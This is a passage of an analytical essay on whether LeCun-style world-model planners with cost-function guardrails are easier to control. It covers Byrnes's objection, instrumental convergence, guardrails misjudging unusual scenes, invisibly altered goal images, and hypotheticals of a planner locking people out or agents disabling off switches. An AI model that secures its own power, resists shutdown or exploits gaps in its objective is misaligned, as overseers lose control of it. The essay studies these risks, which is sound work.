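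The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. In a talk in Seoul in October, LeCun acknowledged that AI can already prove mathematical theorems, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a Chinese press report. By the formula, a 10,000-token proof would need an error rate per token below 0.007% to have an even chance of being correct. Errors also accumulate in a world model's forecasts, so this argument is weak evidence that planners are easier to control.

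A better argument is that a guardrail is a separate term in the objective that the planner evaluates for every candidate plan, whereas a language model's safety training changes the same weights that produce all its other behaviour. 金融界 reports that LeCun made a similar argument in Seoul, saying that fine-tuning can hardly constrain a language model completely, but objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting. He conceded that this isn't simple to build but called it an engineering problem.

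LeCun takes a similar view of recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. In an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed badly designed sandboxes and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, the incidents are also examples of incomplete objectives. An explicit cost function makes it easier to add a missing rule, but someone first has to notice that it is missing.

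LeCun now develops world models at AMI Labs, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In a July 2026 talk, Pascale Fung, one of the company's founders, described an assistant in smart glasses that has to infer what its wearer wants, for example whether someone at a coffee machine wants a cappuccino (Chinese version in 雷峰网, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*). Nobody writes down the goal in such a system, so the objective is only as reliable as the inference.

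### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts much of this architecture as a possible route to powerful AI. But in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he objects that nobody knows which intrinsic costs would make such a system controllable or kind.

Some of the suggested costs could work against control. If a robot has a cost for a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Costs for damage and unsatisfied curiosity could also give it reasons to seek control over its situation. Removing these three costs wouldn't be enough, because almost any goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives an agent reasons to stay switched on and gain resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

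The paper describes the social costs in only a few phrases, so Byrnes works out one way to build them. People rate video frames for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers then freeze it and put it in the cost module. The network could give a nearly perfect score to a scene of people strapped to beds, drugged and thanking the robot.

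In this design, the rating network may incorrectly rate scenes unlike its training examples, and the critic may incorrectly evaluate plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for plans with the lowest cost, including plans whose cost is low only because of an error. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind, but wants researchers to find it before they build the rest of the system.

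LeCun does not appear to have answered this post directly. The Harvard lecture's general answer is to solve alignment through trial and error in sandboxes. It compares designing objectives to making laws, which legislators can amend after someone finds a loophole. Trial and error works as long as people notice failures and can still correct the system. The lecture also lists two unsolved problems that closely match the ones Byrnes raises: how to learn cost modules, and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is inaccurate. The disagreement is mostly about how hard these problems are and whether they have to be solved first.

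One commenter on the post pointed out that the cost module receives embeddings instead of raw video. Byrnes answered that this might make the rating network more reliable, but that people would find it harder to label embeddings they can't read. A fixed cost may also misread the embeddings if the world model continues to learn. Suppose a guardrail reads the mug's height from the 17th number of the embedding. After retraining, that number might represent the brightness of the window. Another commenter suggested updating the world model slowly enough for people to track the changes, and *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to the architecture. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids the problem by keeping its encoder fixed.

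### Changing the objective

The planners in this research support part of LeCun's claim, because a new photograph or cost function changes their behaviour without retraining.

Keeping the world model separate from the goal also protects against some operator mistakes. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed up the two switches. They prove that in such a case no reward can both look right to the supervisor and lead the agent to the safe state. The rewards in this example attach to actions, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If the goal were instead a photograph of the safe state, a planner with an accurate world model would choose the correct switch.

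Byrnes also sees an advantage in separate modules. Engineers know which one predicts the world and which one estimates value, so they can intervene on each even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside. But a commenter warned that values can leak into the world model during training. FF-JEPA shows how a learned component can end up choosing the goal. Demonstrations teach its subgoal network where the block should go, so changing the cost function would not remove that preference.

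The advantage can also disappear when engineers make the system faster. LeCun proposes training a policy to reproduce the planner's actions, so that the agent can perform familiar tasks without planning. This policy uses neither the world model nor the cost module when it acts. If an engineer adds a guardrail afterwards, it won't affect the policy until the policy learns from new examples produced by the planner. The real-arm trials of LeWAM already ran the action generator without the planner.

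### Examining plans before execution

People can inspect a planner's plan before it acts, which they can't do with a policy that maps images directly to actions. But this helps little with current systems. V-JEPA 2-AC planned one movement at a time, so an inspector would have seen where the robot's hand was about to go but not why. LeWAM makes about 50 plans per second, far too many for a person to check.

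Checking the predicted outcome is harder than checking the hand's path. A decoder can turn the prediction into a picture, but the prediction may be wrong. In the bin-picking test by Terver and colleagues, a person who approved the picture would have approved a plan that left the object behind.

A goal image is also harder to interpret than it seems, because the planner uses only the image's embedding. Bhosikar and colleagues altered goal images invisibly, so an inspector who compared the photograph with the task would have found nothing wrong.

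### Guardrails and the encoder

A guardrail computed from embeddings has the same invariances as the goal. If the encoder produces the same embedding whether the stove is on or off, the guardrail can't forbid the robot to touch a hot stove without also forbidding it to touch a cold one.

The 2022 paper acknowledges that the architecture of the encoder and predictor implicitly determines what the system leaves out. To address this, LeCun suggests training the system to predict additional variables that matter for a class of tasks. An engineer could include the temperature of the stove, for example, but has to think of it before training. The configurator could also cause the system to miss something important, because it is supposed to make perception extract what is relevant to the current task. If the task is to move a mug, perception might leave out the candle next to it.

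Some guardrails don't need an embedding. V-JEPA 2-AC limits each hand movement to about 13 cm, and a force sensor can stop an arm that presses too hard. Engineers can state and test such rules in centimetres or newtons, but a rule against frightening a child would need a learned judgement, which brings back the problem that Byrnes describes.

AnySafe, which uses forbidden images, is the closest published test of a replaceable guardrail, though it depended on labelled object positions. No published experiment appears to compare a guardrailed planner with a fine-tuned policy on the same prohibitions, so the claim that the planner would obey them better remains untested.

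### The effects of greater capability

More capable planners would have better forecasts and could search through more and longer plans. This would remove some of the failures described so far and make others worse:

| Failure | Better forecasts | More search |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast misses that a vase will break | Can remove it, if the encoder registers the vase | Can worsen it by finding plans with forecasts that are wrongly good |
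| A reachable goal is too many steps away | Help by making long forecasts usable | Can remove it |
| The mug has too little weight, but a perfect match is possible | Help the planner find the match | Can remove it |
| The goal is impossible | Make the compromise more precise | Makes the compromise closer to the lowest possible cost |
| A learned guardrail misjudges unusual scenes | Don't correct the guardrail | Makes the planner more likely to find such scenes |
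| The photograph leaves out a wish | Don't supply it | Can worsen it by finding new ways to violate the wish |

Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 leads to a scene that a guardrail wrongly rates as safe, and each such plan scores higher than every correctly rated plan. A planner that draws 300 independent candidates finds at least one of these plans 26% of the time. With 9,000 candidates, it finds one more than 99.9% of the time. More search also finds better plans among those rated correctly, so the overall effect depends on how common the errors are and how much they raise a plan's score.

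LeCun proposes forecasting several plausible outcomes for each plan and penalizing plans whose costs vary widely across those outcomes. This can steer the planner away from situations where the world model is uncertain, but it doesn't help when all the forecasts are wrong in the same way. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing plans that are too unfamiliar, but warns that the obvious versions would also stop an agent from learning or inventing anything new.

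Omissions from the goal also matter more as systems become more capable. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people may not mention outcomes they believe are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. A more capable robot may be able to bring about some of these outcomes.

The glass that people kept moving shows how this could happen with a goal photograph. Suppose a planner adds up latent distance over a whole day. When someone moves the glass 20 cm, the total grows by 400 for every step the glass stays there, or 12,000 over 30 steps. A planner that forecasts only a few steps ahead puts the glass back. One that could predict people's habits might reach a lower total by locking the kitchen door, if the lock is outside the picture. A guardrail against locking doors would rule out this plan, but the planner might then block the door with a chair.

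The same forecasts could help with safety. A world model that predicts people's habits might also predict that they would object to being locked out. But the planner would use this prediction only if its cost function penalized their objections, and engineers would have to specify or learn that penalty without creating new loopholes.

### Evidence from small planners

Some conclusions from today's test systems apply at any level of capability. Even a very capable planner can't use latent distance to distinguish outcomes with the same embedding, and it can't use an end-state goal to choose between routes to those outcomes.

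Success rates are much less likely to carry over to more capable planners. Better targets and learned costs have already removed many of the failures in Two-Room and Push-T, so a low success rate today is poor evidence that a more capable planner would fail at the same task.

Finding no failures in these tests is also weak evidence that such planners are easier to control. Push-T contains no people and no off switch, so a planner there can't resist being switched off, whatever its objective. Some of Krakovna and colleagues' grid-world agents did disable an off switch, but they had an exact model of a tiny world, so we can't infer from this how often a planner with a learned model would do the same.

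LeCun expects the approach to extend well beyond robots. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he lists treating patients and controlling industrial processes among the uses of world models that predict the effects of interventions. Trial and error would be riskier in those settings than with a robot on a tabletop.

Researchers could test how capability affects harm in small systems by varying the amount of search and the accuracy of the forecasts while keeping the goal image and guardrails fixed. The scene would need a person who moves objects, a way to switch the robot off and something breakable outside the goal image. If more search reduced the latent distance to the goal but increased harm, this would be direct evidence that a more capable planner was exploiting what its objective left out.
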